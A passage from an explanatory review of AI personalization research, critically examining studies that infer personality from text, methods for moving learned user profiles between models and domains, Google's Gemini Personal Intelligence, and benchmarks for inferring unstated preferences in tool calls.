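| Illustration above | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Average for text, upper limit for behaviour | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 54% |
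| Average for text, risky habits | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Average for text, risk-taking tasks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 51% |

The last two rows assume that text reveals attitudes to risk as well as it reveals the Big Five. An assistant could avoid much of the loss by giving Ruth a questionnaire, but for risky habits that would raise the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.13.

The averages may also overstate how well a system would do when it moves between domains. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) reports that models that predict personality from text do substantially worse outside the domain they were trained on, though still better than chance. The same review found mixed evidence on whether predicted traits relate to the rest of a person's life. A model trained on Facebook posts may therefore fall short of 0.30 on Ruth's work emails.

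### Answering a questionnaire as somebody else

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether a model that reads a person's posts can fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. They used 125 Facebook users with known Big Five scores and at least 25 posts each, typically about 870 words per user. Four models answered 60 questions on each user's behalf, 12 per trait. The researchers converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were from the users' known scores.

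They compared the results with several baselines: the midpoint of the scale, the population average, a random draw from the scores of a large internet sample, and the answers the same models gave without seeing any posts. The table shows the average error for openness when the models answered one question at a time.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the population | 0.68 |
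| GPT-4, no posts | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, with posts | 0.50 |
| Gemma, with posts | 0.49 |
| Gemma, no posts | 0.47 |

GPT-4 beat the random draw and improved when it had the posts, but Gemma, a much smaller model from Google, had a lower error than GPT-4 even though Gemma read no posts. The random draw, which Di Cursi and colleagues treat as their main baseline, is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, random draws have an average error about 40 percent higher than guessing the average score for everyone.

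GPT-4's overall error was 0.50, but this varied with how open users were. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter, where GPT-4 did worse than the random draw. The users as a whole were open, with a typical score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that gave everyone a high score would produce much the same pattern.

Some of the largest improvements came from models that had high error without posts. When all the questions were in one prompt, posts reduced the error of Meta's Llama 3.1 for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. Gemma's error in the same set-up was 0.57 without posts, so Llama may have learned little more from them than how people usually answer. GPT-4's results for agreeableness were more convincing, because posts also helped with the least agreeable users.

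The posts may still have contained information about personality. The correlation of 0.29 that Peters and Matz found came from the same Facebook project. Even an ideal predictor with that correlation would have an average error only about 4 percent lower than guessing the average for everyone, so average error can hardly detect such a weak signal. Di Cursi and colleagues did not report correlations across people, which they argue are less informative on a five-point scale where most scores lie close together.

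In another test, they gave the models each person's real Big Five scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 turned these into consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism, but the three smaller models' answers often moved back towards the average. An assistant built on one of those models might fail to use Ruth's introversion even if it was given her exact score. More text did not reliably help either, although Di Cursi and colleagues examined this for only a few of the longest texts.

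### Newer models and more personal text

All four models in that study are old, and newer ones have produced conflicting results. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews in which 518 Americans talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Four models, including GPT-5 Mini, estimated the participants' traits, and no correlation with self-reports exceeded 0.27. However, Zhu and colleagues had removed punctuation and very common words from the transcripts, which may have hidden useful clues, and their questionnaire had only ten items.

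Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found much better agreement. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds and from daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports as well as or better than several established benchmarks, including how well people's self-ratings usually agree with ratings by others. The average of all seven models' scores performed best. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the sample included more than 160 people, and the study did not directly compare the models with participants' friends or family.

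People probably reveal more when they talk freely about their lives, as they did in the interviews by Park and colleagues, than when they post a holiday photo or answer a colleague. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), an earlier paper by Di Cursi and colleagues, describes a chatbot experiment in which correlations averaged about 0.44 when the chatbot was assessing the user's personality. The results were worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A system that learns from everyday requests for help may therefore be learning from some of the least revealing text.

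*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models' personality estimates agreed better with self-reports as researchers trained the models more specifically for the task, and that large models given only instructions did worst. It is less certain that these gains hold in a new domain, given the losses reported for older methods.

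### Choices written to match a trait

PACIFIC, by Zhao and colleagues, tests whether a model can predict a choice from a personality trait. It first uses PrefEval, an existing benchmark of 1,000 synthetic preferences, each with a four-option question. A language model rated every preference and answer option on the Big Five. Zhao and colleagues then asked questions after replacing the preference that determined the answer with five preferences about other matters in the prompt. These five either shared the missing preference's trait or had mixed traits. The researchers repeated the experiment on their own dataset of 1,200 preferences.

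| Preferences in the prompt | Correct on PrefEval | Correct on PACIFIC's own data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 25.75% |
| Mixed traits | 67.50% | 29.25% |
| Matching trait, from other domains | 82.50% | 63.00% |
| Matching trait, plus two that do not match | 72.92% | 61.75% |

On PrefEval, mixed preferences work somewhat like a control that uses another person's preferences. They account for 21 of the 36 points gained, and only the other 15 depended on matching the trait. The benchmark's questions are hard because the generic answer tends to conflict with what the user wants, so any set of firm preferences, even another person's, might lead a model away from it.

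On PACIFIC's own data, matching the trait accounts for 34 of the 37 points, but the link between trait and choice was partly built into that data. For example, one extraverted preference in the dataset is for standing close to the stage at concerts. The matching question is about how to get tickets for a music festival, and the options are a pass for the area in front of the stage, a reserved grandstand seat, a cheap seat in the upper levels and a private lounge. Only the pass suits an extravert, so a model can choose it if it has learned from the user's other preferences that they like parties. A real extravert might prefer the grandstand for a reason unrelated to the trait, such as a bad knee.

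Zhao and colleagues also had to decide how each trait affects choices. For four traits, they assumed that people choose options that match their personality, so organized people like structured tools. For neuroticism they assumed the opposite, because anxious people look for safety. An anxious traveller would accept a three-hour wait between flights, while a calm one would risk a 45-minute connection. Both rules are plausible and draw on psychological research, but real correlations between traits and behaviour are rarely above 0.4.

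The table's results on PACIFIC's own data come from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38 percent with no preferences, 61.5 percent with mixed ones and 99.25 percent with matching ones. Strong models can thus apply a trait almost perfectly when they are given the right evidence and the trait determines the answer. Gemini may have had an advantage, because Zhao and colleagues used the same model to generate the data. GPT-4o mini answered 50.5 percent correctly with no preferences, twice the chance rate, so the intended answers were not always hard to guess.

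Small models may also misjudge people whose traits sound unflattering. When Gemma had to name the trait behind a preference, it did well on high trait scores but recognized low ones at most 40 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its training discouraged it from calling users disorganized or disagreeable, for example. The workplace profiles in ASPECT had a similar bias.

#### Finding the right preferences without labels

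Real histories don't come with trait labels, so an assistant would have to find the relevant preferences itself. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a vector search like the one in CIPHER. With an ordinary search, which looks for similar content, Gemma's accuracy was 30.25 percent. They then trained the search model to place questions and preferences with the same trait close together and those with different traits further apart. Accuracy rose to 43 percent, compared with 63 percent when Gemma was given correctly matched preferences.

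This method relies on each question having its own trait. The festival question belongs with extraverted preferences because it was written to accompany one. In everyday use, an introvert and an extravert could ask for tickets in the same words, so the question wouldn't show which of them was asking. An assistant would search only Ruth's history and would have to work out which of her preferences are relevant to the festival. PACIFIC doesn't test that on any real person's history.

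#### What fifteen annotators confirmed

Zhao and colleagues checked their data with 15 annotators, who took a Big Five test and then judged questions that matched their own strongest trait. When asked to pick the option that best fitted a stated preference, the annotators chose the intended one 78 percent of the time and mostly agreed with one another. This confirms that the questions make sense, but it doesn't show that the annotators' traits affected their answers, because a person with any personality could match a festival ticket to a stated wish to stand near the stage.

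In a check more relevant to transfer, the annotators reported whether they themselves preferred the intended option to the other three, and 91 percent of their answers were favourable. But each annotator judged only questions for a trait they had. Introverts might also have approved of some of the extraverts' options, in which case the trait would not explain the choice. The figure is also surprisingly high. If a trait correlated at 0.3 with a choice between two equally popular options, people in the upper half of the trait would choose the matching option about 60 percent of the time. The annotators had stronger traits than this group, but the gap between 60 and 91 percent is large enough to suggest that they were partly judging whether the option seemed reasonable.

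A better check would be to hide the stated preferences, give the same questions to people with high and low scores on each trait, and compare their choices.

### From an essay to a choice of job

*Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (Varadarajan, Mahwish et al., 2025) tested the full path from text to behaviour with real people. In the study, 502 students wrote about a recent difficult decision and what they had considered. Their essays averaged 186 words and were often about college, careers, money or relationships.

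The students then imagined looking for their first job:

1. They rated how much they would like various commutes, salaries, offices and holiday benefits, and how much each of these mattered to them.
2. They received two job offers, each better in some respects and worse in others. One company, picked at random, was next to a lively shopping mall, and the other was in a dull industrial area.
3. They chose a job and rated everything again.

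People often come to like the features of whatever they have chosen. Varadarajan and colleagues recorded whether each student's ratings had moved towards the chosen job and whether that job was the one near the mall. They call this combination a cognitive style, meaning a habitual way of thinking.

| Ratings moved towards the chosen job | Picked the job near the mall | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
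| Yes | Yes | 66% |
| No | Yes | 17% |
| Yes | No | 11% |
| No | No | 6% |

The target was therefore more how students decided than which commute or salary they preferred. Choosing the job near the mall is also an imperfect sign of influence, because the location was random and some students would have chosen that job anyway. If 17 percent chose the other job despite its location, probably about as many chose the job near the mall regardless of its location. They would make up about a fifth of the students counted as influenced.

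Varadarajan and colleagues report that language predicted the four groups with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the groups. The share of a student's writing that gave causal explanations reached 0.81 alone. GPT-style prompting of a small Gemma model with four examples reached 0.79, and a much richer numerical representation of the essays reached only 0.69.

The essays may contribute little to these scores. If the calculation pools all four groups, a model that gives everyone the same probabilities (66, 17, 11 and 6 percent), regardless of their essays, also has an AUC of 0.81. That would explain why one number did better than a detailed representation of the text, since a model with little information predicts probabilities close to the group sizes.

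The differences between groups support this reading. Causal explanations best distinguished the smallest group, with a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.58. For the other three groups, the AUC is at most about 0.54. These small differences are hard to reconcile with Varadarajan and colleagues' description of the groups as highly differentiable.

They also used an existing model to estimate the students' Big Five traits from their essays, so this directly tests personality as the link. Each group differed from the rest by at most 0.20 standard deviations on any trait, and by at most 0.03 on extraversion. Converted to correlations, the largest of these differences is about 0.07. With 502 students, a correlation below about 0.09 is hard to distinguish from zero. The result is consistent with the 0.02 to 0.12 expected from multiplying published correlations.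 A short student essay may also be weaker evidence than most.

Wright and colleagues report more encouraging results. The traits their models inferred from recordings and diaries also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. However, the trait scores may partly record what people had just described. Someone who describes a stressful week in a video diary, for example, will probably score high on neuroticism and also report more stress. Predicting the same person's choice of holiday or pension from that score would be a harder test.

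## Portable profiles: moving a learned preference between systems

Big Five scores are easy to move between systems, but they predict few choices well. Richer profiles usually stay inside the system that produced them. Two methods from 2026 aim to make richer profiles portable. AlignXplore+ trains a model to write summaries of people that other models can read. Meta-LoRA stores part of what it learns in a model's parameters and adjusts those parameters to a new domain with a few examples.

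### Why most profiles do not travel

Many recommenders store each customer and each product as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To score a product for a customer, the system multiplies their vectors position by position and adds up the results. Suppose a bookshop's recommender gives Ruth the vector (2, 1), sagas (1, 0) and thrillers (0, 1). Sagas then score 2 for her and thrillers score 1. A second shop could train the same kind of recommender on the same books and get (0, 1) for sagas and (1, 0) for thrillers, because nothing in the training fixes what each position stands for. If the second shop used Ruth's vector unchanged, thrillers would score 2 for her and sagas would score 1.

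Adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that some systems train for each person, have the same problem because each one adjusts the weights of a specific model. In a model with different weights, the same adjustment has unpredictable effects, and if the layers differ in size, it cannot be applied at all.

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, the paper that introduces AlignXplore+, proposes writing profiles in plain language instead. Any language model can read "prefers long family stories to fast plots", but that doesn't make the sentence relevant to Ruth's pension. Any model can also read her original reviews, so a summary is worth writing only if it is shorter or more useful than the reviews.

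### Training a model to write summaries

AlignXplore+ learns from three datasets: purchases of books on Amazon, clicks on news articles (a dataset called MIND), and Reddit posts with a preferred and a rejected reply (AlignX). The training has five steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the earlier part of a person's history and one later choice, such as two news articles. It doesn't see which one the person picked. It writes a summary of the preferences that bear on that choice, then does the same for several other later choices.
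2. The model uses each summary to predict the choice it was written for. The system discards summaries that lead to a wrong prediction, and drops anyone with fewer than three left.
3. The model merges the remaining summaries into one. The system keeps the result only if it predicts at least 80 percent of the choices used to check it.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns from about 540,000 such examples to write a summary directly from a history.
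5. Reinforcement learning improves the smaller model further. It writes several summaries of the same history, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned more.

In step 1, aiming at particular later choices prevents summaries that would fit almost anyone. However, the system used only choices to which a separately trained model already gave a probability of at least 90 percent, so the examples favour people who are easy to predict.

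The reward in step 5 is the probability that a separate model, the reader, assigns to the person's real choice when it has the summary:

r = P(reader picks the real choice, given the summary)

A summary also has to remain useful when new evidence arrives, so the full reward for an early summary adds a discounted term for its later versions:

R = r + γ × (average reward of the updated summaries)

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and an early summary of Ruth's news reading leads the reader to give her real choice a probability of 0.60. After seeing more of her clicks, the model writes four updated versions, which score 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, an average of 0.75. The early summary's full reward is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.975. A rival summary that scored 0.65 at first, but whose updates averaged only 0.55, would get 0.925. The first summary should rank higher because it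 leads to better updates.

The published formula does not quite achieve this. For each person, the system updates only one early summary, picked at random, but the formula adds the resulting term to all of them, so the term cannot favour one over another. However, removing the term lowered scores by 0.5 to 2.6 points in tests where the model had to update its summaries, so the software may add it only to the summary that was updated.

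### Results across tasks and models

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, AlignXplore+ averaged 75.10 percent on nine benchmarks. The average was 72.12 percent with summaries by Qwen3-8B without the special training, and 73.58 percent with summaries by DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times as large. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came on the three datasets used in training, where it averaged 6.4 points, compared with 1.3 points on the other six benchmarks. Three of those six scores come from P-SOUPS, the dataset with six synthetic users.

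The summaries carried over to a new kind of task. On HiCUPID, a benchmark in which the model writes a personalized answer, the reader scored 47.02 with the raw conversations and 62.42 with summaries by AlignXplore+. But it scored 60.05 with summaries by the untrained model, so most of the gain came from having a summary rather than from the training.

Summaries also lose information. When predicting which of two films someone preferred, the reader was right 88.57 percent of the time when given the raw history and 75.80 percent when given the summary. TALLRec, a recommender trained on the same three datasets, predicted book choices better than AlignXplore+ (94.91 against 86.39 percent) but scored only 47.41 on HiCUPID. A written profile was thus somewhat less accurate in the source setting but useful elsewhere.

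The results for transfer between models are stronger. This table shows how often three readers picked the preferred Reddit reply in AlignX.

| Reader | Raw history | Summary by untrained Qwen3-8B | Summary by AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.63% | 62.73% | 75.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.96% | 60.46% | 73.90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.50% | 52.23% | 69.90% |

The summaries were almost as useful to Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, as to the model they were first tested with. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also did well with the summaries, but it did nearly as well with the raw history. A capable model may therefore need the summaries mainly to save space.

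Everyday records often lack the options a person rejected. Removing these options from the AlignX histories lowered AlignXplore+'s accuracy from 75.03 to 63.76 percent. Updating an old summary instead of rereading the full history caused a smaller drop, from 75.10 to 73.17 percent on average over the nine benchmarks.

### A cross-domain test with two different people

None of these results shows that someone's preferences in one domain predict their choices in another. The paper addresses this with a separate experiment that combines MIND and AlignX. No person appears in both datasets, so the researchers converted every history into a vector and selected the 1,000 most similar pairs of people, one from each dataset. They then swapped the targets within each pair.

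Suppose Ruth, a user in AlignX, mostly prefers replies about American elections, and Omar, a user in MIND, mostly reads election news. The model summarizes Ruth's history, and the reader uses the summary to predict which of two articles Omar clicked. In the other direction, the reader uses a summary of Omar's clicks to predict which of two Reddit replies Ruth preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

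| Evidence | Choice to predict | Untrained Qwen3-8B | AlignXplore+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit preferences | A similar person's news clicks | 57.90% | 74.90% |
| News clicks | A similar person's Reddit preferences | 50.40% | 51.10% |

Both models summarized the same histories for the same reader, so the 17-point difference in the first row means AlignXplore+ must have recorded something more useful for predicting news clicks, in a form that worked outside Reddit. It may have described people's interests more precisely. It may also have learned what news readers in general tend to click, since its training rewarded summaries that predicted choices in MIND. Testing a summary of a randomly chosen Reddit user would help separate these explanations. If that summary predicted clicks nearly as well, the match between the two people would hardly matter.

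The experiment cannot show that one person's preferences carry over, because it uses evidence from one person to predict another's choice. It resembles a control that uses someone else's data, without the main test that uses the person's own. The score of 74.90 percent is higher than the 71.36 percent that AlignXplore+ achieved on the ordinary MIND test, where it summarized the reader's own clicks. The two scores involve different people and articles, and the matched pairs may be unusually easy to predict, but the comparison shows how well a system can score using evidence from a stranger with similar interests.

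Matching people by their histories also creates the relationship that a test of transfer is supposed to measure. A real person might discuss knitting on Reddit and read news about interest rates, but matching would be unlikely to produce such a pair of histories. The test is therefore probably too easy as a measure of transfer between subjects. It could be too hard in another respect, because one person's two histories might reflect common values that two people with similar interests don't share.

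The score in the second row is indistinguishable from guessing, since with 1,000 choices, chance alone could easily move it by three points. The paper attributes the failure to the source, because a click contains less information than a choice between two replies. It also acknowledges that it could only simulate transfer by combining existing datasets. *MemoryCD* does have data on the same Amazon reviewers in several domains, but the data cover only shopping.

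### Rewriting one profile for each task

Even a good general summary contains much that is irrelevant to any one request. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether a model could adapt a finished profile to the task. The method, AlignXada, has a language model write instructions for shortening profiles, such as which evidence to keep for a professional email. It tries the instructions on 20 examples from other users, revises them based on the errors, and keeps the version that does best on separate examples.

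Across 13 tasks and three readers, the rewritten profiles raised scores by an average of 3.82 points while using 22.8 percent of the original length. Selecting the passages whose words best matched the request lowered scores by 3.46 points, perhaps because word matching misses preferences that are only indirectly relevant.

The best profile also depended on which model used it. For professional emails, rewriting raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 12.5 points but slightly lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. A plain-text profile can be moved between models without conversion, but it is not equally useful to all of them.

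These users were again composites, each combining an Amazon reviewer's history with that of a person from a set of conversations with assistants, after a check that their preferences did not conflict. Part of the benefit may have come from removing the other person's information, since the average gain with Qwen3-8B as the reader was 2.27 points for the composites, compared with 1.30 for the conversations alone and 1.69 for the reviewers alone.

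Liu and colleagues also found that the general profiles, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from complete histories, contained only 34.0 percent of the preferences needed for the conversation tasks. When a general profile included a needed preference, the rewritten version kept it 83.3 percent of the time. Most of the loss therefore happened when a model first condensed the person's history.

### A shared starting point for adapters

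Wang and colleagues store lasting preferences in a written summary but use an adapter for the rest. An adapter trained from scratch on a handful of examples tends to learn incidental details of those examples. If Ruth's only two questions about food concern a birthday party, the adapter may learn that she always wants cake.

The method therefore begins with meta-learning. It treats each combination of a user and a domain as a small exercise. In each exercise, the system starts from a shared adapter, makes five updates using a few of the user's examples, and measures the error on other examples from that user. It then changes the shared starting point to reduce this error. After many exercises, a few updates from that starting point are usually enough to adapt to a user in a given domain.

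For a new user and domain, the system minimizes

error on the user's examples + g × distance from the starting point

The distance counts changes to sensitive parameters more heavily. The weight g depends on the number of examples, K, and on how uncertain the model is about them, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

g = (1 + H) / K

If H is 0.4, g falls from 1.4 with one example to 0.28 with five. A single odd request can therefore move the adapter only a little, while consistent evidence can move it further.

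Information about the new domain comes from a graph of the domains used in training. Each point in the graph is a domain, described by its subjects, how people ask about them, and the usual form of the answers. Links connect similar domains. To describe the new domain, the system finds up to five relevant ones, blends their descriptions, and turns the result into a vector that takes the place of a word in the prompt. For example, the system might use the format of technology answers for finance without carrying over any user's preferences about gadgets.

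### What Meta-LoRA achieved on HiCUPID

The main test used ten HiCUPID domains for training and five others (politics, music, finance, beauty and food) for testing. The main measure was the win rate, the percentage of cases in which an evaluating model prefers the system's answer to the benchmark's own. Meta-LoRA's win rate was 79.4 percent in the training domains and between 69.5 and 76.9 percent in the new ones. Wang and colleagues report that it fell 5.98 points across domains, a loss 47.9 percent smaller than the 11.44 points for DEP, the competing method that lost least. The published scores for the five domains give a loss of 6.18 points.

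The loss calculation leaves out how well the model does with no evidence about the person, so a small loss does not necessarily mean a large retained share. A method that ignored its users could have a loss of zero. The win rates are more informative. PROPER, the strongest competitor in the training domains, trailed Meta-LoRA by 3.1 points there and by about 10 points in the new domains.

However, in these tests, every method that could use examples from the new domain received five from the user. Performance without such examples is a closer measure of pure cross-domain transfer. The next table gives the average win rate in the five new domains as the researchers added each part of the method.

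| What the system used | No examples from the new domain | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary of the user | 55.8% | 59.3% |
| Summary and domain information | 59.0% | 63.4% |
| The same, with an ordinary shared starting point for the adapter | 59.2% | 68.4% |
| Full method | 59.5% | 73.2% |

Without examples from the new domain, the summary alone came within four points of the full method. The adapter added almost nothing until it had such examples, and then it accounted for most of the improvement. The adapter mainly helps the method learn quickly from same-domain examples, which is useful but different from transferring a preference across domains.

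The users are also synthetic, and the way their preferences were assigned limits what could transfer. Mok, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 1,500 users for HiCUPID in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants*. They gave each user one preference, opinion or experience in each of 25 domains, sampled from 150 possibilities, and had GPT-4o write conversations that hinted at it. They describe no step that makes a user's taste in music consistent with their taste in food. If the sampling was independent, even a perfect model could not infer one from the other.

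HiCUPID may have no connection between domains to find, which is the reverse of the problem with PACIFIC, where the researchers built that connection into the data. A model is more likely to carry over the skill of noticing a stated preference, working it into an answer and using a suitable format. The five examples could also teach that skill, or they could reveal the answer. Each user has only one such preference per domain, so examples about food are likely to concern the preference that the test question requires. Testing with five examples from a different user would show how much of the gain depended on the user's own examples, but Wang and colleagues did not report such a control.

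The result for unseen users supports the same conclusion. These users had no history, so the system received a neutral statement in place of a summary. Meta-LoRA's win rate was 43.5 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the best competitor and 5.1 percent for the unmodified model. The 110.2 percent relative improvement over the competitor is impressive, but it cannot come from knowing the individual. Wang and colleagues say that the method cannot infer a user's own tendencies without evidence. A second measure, which compares an answer's similarity to the personalized reference with its similarity to a generic one, was only slightly higher for Meta-LoRA (0.027) than for the best competitor (0.024). Much of a high win rate can therefore come from giving the kind of answer the evaluator likes in that domain.

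Wang and colleagues also tested Meta-LoRA on LaMP-QA, which uses naturally occurring questions. Meta-LoRA's win rates were 69.9 percent on questions about parenting and 67.8 percent on those about relationships with other people, compared with 59.6 and 59.1 percent for PROPER. This makes it less likely that Meta-LoRA works only on conversations invented by GPT-4o. But the systems again had five examples from the target domain, so the result is stronger evidence of fast adaptation than of transfer.

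### Written profiles and adapters compared

The two methods' HiCUPID scores do not show which method is better, because they come from different models and evidence, but the practical differences are clearer.

| | AlignXplore+ | Meta-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A written summary | A written summary and a temporary adapter |
| Use in another model | Immediate | The summary moves; the adapter and domain vector need new training |
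| What the user can read | The whole profile | Only the summary |
| Examples from the new domain | Not needed | Optional, but responsible for most of the gain |
| Main cross-domain evidence | Two different people matched by their histories | Synthetic users with separately sampled preferences |

Meta-LoRA's training procedure works with more than one model. On Qwen3-8B it reached an average win rate of 70.9 percent in new domains. But Wang and colleagues had to train new adapters for that model, so the learned parameters were not portable. A company that changed its model every few months would have to repeat the training each time, though it could keep its customers' written profiles.

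Readable profiles also make mistakes easier to find. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* includes the example of a person who followed American politics on Reddit. The untrained Qwen3-8B listed gun control among this person's main interests, although the person had rejected the relevant post. AlignXplore+ avoided that error but produced two conflicting summaries of the same person. In one, written without the rejected replies, the person was comfortable with sarcastic criticism of Donald Trump. In the other, written from a history that also included film choices, the person preferred serious analysis to humour and satire. Anyone who compared the two summaries could spot the conflict and ask the person about it, but the same conflict between two adapters would be almost invisible. Omissions are harder to find by reading a profile, because people may not notice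 a missing preference until an assistant ignores it.

The two systems require work at different times. AlignXplore+ needed 64 graphics processors for its reinforcement learning alone, but adding a new person then takes only one summary, which many systems can reuse. Wang and colleagues list two processors for their experiments, but their system has to adapt again for each new combination of user and domain. Answering took 3.42 seconds on average with the five updates and 2.45 seconds without them. Ruth would hardly notice the extra second when asking one question about a holiday. She would be more likely to notice having to supply five examples of holidays she liked before the adapter could help her much.

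## Assistants with memory: preferences missed and preferences misapplied

Commercial assistants already use what they know about a person in one domain to help with tasks in another. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data, and warned users about the mistakes the assistant would make. Such an assistant can fail to use a preference when it should, or use one when it shouldn't, and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure both failures.

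### Google's Personal Intelligence

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), Google vice-president Josh Woodward describes asking Gemini about tyres for his family's minivan. Gemini found photos of road trips to Oklahoma and suggested all-weather tyres as well as tyres for daily driving. This looks like transfer from photos to shopping, although a tyre shop might have offered any customer the same two options.

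Google's technical paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains how the feature works. A person's emails and photos often far exceed the million tokens that Gemini 3 can read at once, so the system searches for relevant items and condenses them, a step Google calls "context packing". If Ruth asks for restaurants near her hotel, the system looks up the hotel booking, then her past restaurant reservations and saved places, and bases its recommendations on what it finds.

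Woodward warns that Gemini may connect unrelated topics or misread what it finds. It might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that someone loves golf, when the person is there for a son who plays. In Venkatachary's example, someone buys heavy metal tickets as a present for a brother and then receives suggestions for heavy metal concerts.

A different problem, which Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision", arises even when the profile is correct. Someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Someone with a marathon coming up asks which socks to buy and hears only about running socks. Telling Gemini "I don't like golf" fixes an incorrect profile, but the coffee lover has nothing to correct. Corrections don't always last either. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user says they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse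 recommendation a week later. Neither document gives a rate for any of these errors.

Google has since extended the feature beyond the paying US subscribers who first had it. In June it made personalized image generation free for eligible US users (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Brings Free Personalized Gemini AI Images to Millions of Users*). In October it brought Personal Intelligence to cars through Android Auto, where Gemini can suggest restaurants that match the driver's preferences (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel*). Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* now lists Calendar, Drive, Maps and Wallet among the apps people can connect.

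The data may also affect advertising. By default, Google does not use the content of Gmail, Drive and Photos for targeted ads. But *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos data for ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that a revised privacy policy allows Google to personalize ads with information people share through Personal Intelligence. A mistaken belief that somebody loves golf could influence the ads they see as well as the answers they get.

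### Filling in a setting the user left out

Suppose someone has used an assistant to find a cheap restaurant, a free tourist attraction and a compact rental car. They now ask it to book a flight and don't mention a cabin class. The booking tool needs one, and nothing in the history concerns flights. The assistant could ask, or it could choose economy because it infers that this person likes to save money.

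Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, built a benchmark called MPT from such cases. It has 4,695 requests based on 459 histories, averaging 15 conversations each. Five kinds of preference link the tools: spending little, spending a lot, liking a particular celebrity, saving energy, and doing things alone. In some requests the missing value appears repeatedly in the history, so the assistant can copy it. In others it appears once. In the remaining 1,376 it never appears, and the assistant has to infer it from the user's choices with other tools.

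The table shows five language models' average F1 scores, scaled from 0 to 100, when the request itself gives no clues.

| What the model received | Value appears repeatedly | Value appears once | Value never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| LangMem (a structured profile) | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
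| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Only the last column measures transfer. A-Mem helped considerably when the history contained the answer, but did worse than the unprocessed history when it didn't. Well-organized records make it easier to repeat a past choice, but that helps little with a new kind of choice.

PREFINE is the method that Yoon, Kim and Kim propose. It keeps a short written guess about what the user prefers and revises it after every conversation:

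1. **Generate.** A language model reads the latest conversation, the settings used in it and the previous guess, and writes a new guess, such as "prefers cheap restaurants".
2. **Verify.** The model compares the guess with the whole history. It checks whether the evidence supports the guess, whether the guess is general enough, whether an assistant could act on it, and whether it still holds.
3. **Refine.** If the guess fails, the model explains why and tries again, up to five times. "Prefers cheap restaurants" might become "chooses low-cost options when travelling and eating out".

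Most of the benefit comes from the second step. In a test with three models, the full history scored 29.7 on requests without clues, and unchecked guesses scored 21.5. Rewriting the guesses up to five times without checking them lowered the score to 13.4. With checking, the score reached 55.7 after one round of rewriting and 57.9 after five.

Yoon, Kim and Kim also added seven tools that the system had not encountered when it wrote its guesses. With GPT-OSS-20B as the assistant, the score was 41.7 with the full history and 66.7 with PREFINE. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 24.6 and 43.7. LangMem scored 66.0 and 41.0 with the same two models, close to PREFINE, so an ordinary written profile may transfer to new tools almost as well. These scores are higher than the same models' scores on the main transfer requests, which suggests the new tools were easier.

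In a manual check, PREFINE's final guess included at least one of the user's real preferences in 83 percent of histories, but PREFINE scored only 32.3 on the main transfer requests. About a third of the histories support several preferences, so some guesses may have included a real preference but not the one needed. The assistants probably also failed to apply some preferences that PREFINE had correctly recorded.

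The researchers assembled each MPT user from separate conversations, because the largest set of travel and restaurant conversations did not identify who was speaking. They looked for choices that consistently pointed to one preference. In MPT, someone who eats cheaply also flies economy because the researchers defined the preference that way. Kang and Lee compared what Amazon shoppers spent in different categories and found that real customers are less consistent.

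Some of the answers may also be easy to guess. In MPT's list of preferences, economy is the only flight class linked to a preference, and "on" is the only energy-saving setting. A system that always chose these values could do well on those requests without learning anything about the user. The main results don't include a score for a model without history, so it is impossible to calculate a retained share.

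### Preferences that the assistant knows but does not use

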